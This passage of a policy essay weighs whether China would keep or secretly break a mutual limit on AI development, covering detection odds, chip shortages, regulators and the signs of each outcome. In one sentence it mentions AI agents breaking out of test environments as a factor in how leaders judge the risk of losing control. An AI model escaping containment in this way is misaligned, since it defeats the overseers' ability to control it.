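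Beliefs about the rival matter as much. Qian argues that Americans judge the gap with China less by benchmarks than by how threatened they feel, and Chinese leaders may do the same. Trump gives them reason to assume the worst about American intentions. On 19 November 2026 he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" what he calls superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The present situation is therefore closer to the racing case. With no agreement to violate, Beijing has less reason to hide a programme and can back its labs openly, as it does now.

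Some secret weapons programmes have been discovered much sooner than others. American analysts knew about China's bomb programme before its first test, while Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, stayed hidden for about 15 years. If the chance of discovery over five years is *p* = 0.3 and the risk is the same every year, the annual risk is about 7%. At that rate, a programme would stay hidden for 15 years about a third of the time, so the Soviet Union needed only moderate luck to keep Biopreparat secret for that long.

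China's chip shortage makes a large AI programme harder to hide and less useful. David Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against about 6.9 million for the United States. A secret programme that needed the equivalent of 100,000 B300s would take most of Huawei's annual output, or more than all of it, and Chinese labs would surely notice when their chips stopped arriving. But Beijing could also use Nvidia chips already in the country or chips from other Chinese makers. Feith supports tighter export controls, so he has an interest in stressing the shortage.

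The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems could sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, a secret programme becomes more valuable and easier to supply unnoticed. These changes would shift the model's first two terms against restraint.

**The penalty for being caught** developing AI in secret is whatever other countries can still take away. When Washington restricted rented computing power in November 2026, it lost some of its ability to punish a broken promise. It could restore the threat by giving Chinese labs access to chips under an agreement and making clear that cheating would end that access.

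Beliefs probably vary most about **loss of control**. An official who has read about agents breaking out of test environments may put *q* well above 3.5%. Eric Xu of Huawei, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face such risks, would presumably put it lower for now. *D* depends on whether leaders think they could cut the power in time.

American labs also affect this calculation. A runaway American AI could do as much damage in China as a Chinese one, so only the risk that a Chinese programme adds counts against it. Suppose the American race already carries a 10% chance of a disaster that would ruin both countries. A Chinese programme adds risk only in the other 90% of cases, so the 18% threshold in the racing case rises to 20%. Leaders who think the world is already in great danger may therefore see less reason to hold back.

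**Disloyal managers** have a smaller effect in this example. Each percentage point added to *r* lowers the threshold for *q* by only half a point. Leaders with no fear of losing control would need to put the chance of betrayal above 11% to keep the agreement, and above 40% to hold back from a race. Xi's purges suggest that he takes the danger seriously, but they may also have persuaded him that he can deal with it.

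The model leaves out the possibility that leaders could start a programme, watch for warning signs and cancel it if the danger grew. That option makes starting look less risky, but Gorbachev's apparent difficulty in ending Biopreparat's work suggests that they should not count on being able to stop. The model also treats the leadership as one person who expects to live with the results. The Party may plan to rule for generations, but Xi is 73 and may care more about what AI can do for him in the next ten years.

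### Confidence, weakness and the timing of control

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan offer a rival explanation. They argue that Beijing tightens control over technology when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels behind. If they are right, Beijing's motive matters less than how strong it feels at the time, and a limit is likely to last only as long as Beijing stays confident.

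They divide China's AI policy since 2017 into four eras. From 2017 to early 2020, China saw itself as catching up, and the state invested heavily in AI and regulated it very little. From 2020 to late 2022 it was confident, with the economy growing 8.4% in 2021 and Chinese companies such as SenseTime dominating the world market for facial recognition. Beijing disciplined its technology companies and wrote rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The third era began when ChatGPT showed that China was behind, just as growth slumped and people protested against pandemic lockdowns. Regulators softened their rules on generative AI after Chinese scholars and companies such as Baidu pressed for changes. The fourth era began when DeepSeek's R1 model restored Beijing's confidence in early 2025.

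Singer and Sheehan see signs of tighter control since then. Authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. But the economy stayed weak while the labs did well, so the two conditions that used to push policy in the same direction now push it in opposite directions. Singer and Sheehan think this makes Beijing's next moves unusually hard to predict.

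The thesis explains timing better than the Party's motives do, because those motives hardly changed between 2021 and 2023 while policy changed a great deal. It explains less well what Beijing chose to limit. Officials never reopened the Bitcoin mines when growth slowed, and the state took its small stakes in Alibaba's subsidiaries in January 2023, when it was supposedly loosening. Confidence seems to govern the limits that slow growth or technological progress, while Beijing can keep those that do little harm to either in good times and bad.

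The record is also short, with only three changes of direction in eight years. Until 2025, confidence in technology and economic growth moved together, so nobody can tell which mattered more. The thesis doesn't really compete with regime security as an explanation, since leaders who loosen control after street protests are also trying to stay in power.

American pressure on the labs is now providing a test. Ding and Anderson report that in early November 2026 an official at the NDRC, the planning agency that Singer and Sheehan associate with looser regulation, said China was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. A new American chip rule took effect later that month. VOA, summarising a Reuters report, cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all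 its overseas computing power. If Singer and Sheehan are right, the standards should now arrive late or weakened. Strict standards imposed while the labs were falling behind would suggest that officials feared what the models could do.

If the thesis is right, a mutual slowdown would be hard to reach. American leaders are most likely to consider one when they feel safely ahead, which is when Beijing would feel behind and be least willing to restrain its labs. If China took the lead, the two governments would probably swap positions. An agreement would be easiest while both thought the race was roughly even, but a single impressive model can change that perception.

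### Regulators who answer to the Party

Even if the leaders sincerely adopted a limit, the agencies enforcing it would answer to them. The CAC and the courts can discipline Alibaba, but neither could order the Politburo to close a hidden laboratory. If the leaders changed their minds, the regulator would have to help them or not interfere.

Local officials could also weaken enforcement. During the campaign against smog in the 2010s, some officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local factories, and the central government had to send its own inspectors. A city that had invested in an AI lab would have a similar reason to help it pass an inspection.

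One answer to this objection is that self-enforcing restraint does not need an independent regulator, because a Party that can shut Sichuan's mines overnight can also make the labs obey. Beijing can also use central inspection teams to bypass local officials when it cares enough. Independent agencies do not guarantee restraint elsewhere either, since democracies also run secret weapons programmes, although legislators, courts and journalists there have more chance of exposing them.

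This answer works only if the leaders know the risks. A regulator whose career depends on leaders who want the programme has a strong incentive to tell them that it is under control. The leaders' estimate of *q* would then be too low, and restraint could fail without anyone deciding to abandon it. The programme's managers would have the same bias, and secrecy would keep out the researchers most likely to correct them. Chinese officials have ignored unwelcome reports before, including the one Yin Shusheng wrote in 1963 about the herders driven off the site of Plant 221.

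Xi could reduce the problem by giving two Party bodies opposite incentives, for example by letting the discipline inspectors earn credit for finding violations that the CAC had missed. This would give him better information but would not reassure Washington. Foreign inspectors might both inform him and reassure Washington. China already admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors to some civil nuclear sites. But as a recognised nuclear-weapon state it chooses which sites to offer, and it does not offer its weapons plants. An AI agreement on the same terms would exclude the sites where a secret programme would most likely be.

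### Signs to watch for

Most Chinese policies on AI would make sense under either outcome, so the useful signs are those that would be surprising under one of them. These would favour genuine restraint:

- A capability limit that covers state institutes and the army as well as companies. The mandatory standard on agent safety, if it applied to systems that labs use only internally, would be a small step towards this.
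- Officials stopping a training run at a lab they favour, or delaying one until its developers had proved that they could control the model.
- A costly limit that survives a period when Chinese labs are falling further behind.
- A report through the US–China incident channel about an accident at a state laboratory.
- Foreign access to the activity logs of chips in Chinese data centres, including some that the state runs.

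These would favour secret development:

- A cap on private labs that exempts state bodies, followed by a transfer of chips or engineers to them.
- Leading researchers who stop publishing and attending conferences at about the same time, as American nuclear physicists did in the 1940s.
- Chip production or electricity use well above what the known data centres need.
- A new Party commission with the power to requisition people and equipment, like the one Zhou Enlai chaired for the bomb.
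- An offer to let foreigners check the companies, with a refusal to discuss anything the state runs.

Some of the state's recent projects would make a hidden programme easier. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, officials and engineers presented a plan to join the country's computing resources into a single grid (China Daily, *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*, 2026). A new state company, China National Data Group, will bring together data now scattered among regions and industries (The News International, *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*). Both projects have ordinary economic purposes, and China would probably have set them up even if its leaders didn't want a secret programme.

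The chip shortage may also draw private labs towards the state without any order from Beijing. War on the Rocks reported in mid-2026 that DeepSeek was favouring state-backed investors who could give it access to computing power over those who could offer only money, and attributed this more to scarcity than to any wish to please the government. A fall in the market could have a similar effect. One Chinese venture capitalist, in ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, compared AI investing to a children's game in which players pass a flower around and whoever holds it when the drum stops loses. If private investors were left with losses, state funds could buy their shares cheaply.

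There is stronger evidence that the state is not gathering AI into one programme. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes a system in which the government provides electricity, data centres, support for chipmakers and training for engineers, and companies compete on top of it. Officials describe this as "the government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". Provinces and cities also compete with one another. The number of companies has been growing too. By October 2026, three large companies from other parts of the technology industry had started developing their own language models, according to The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. A government preparing to move scarce chips into a secret laboratory would be more likely to discourage new entrants.

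The computing grid would be a better sign once it was running. If officials published how much capacity it had and which customers used it, outsiders could compare the totals with chip sales and electricity use. A large block of computing power with no named user would be suspicious, though it might be for weather forecasting or an ordinary military project.
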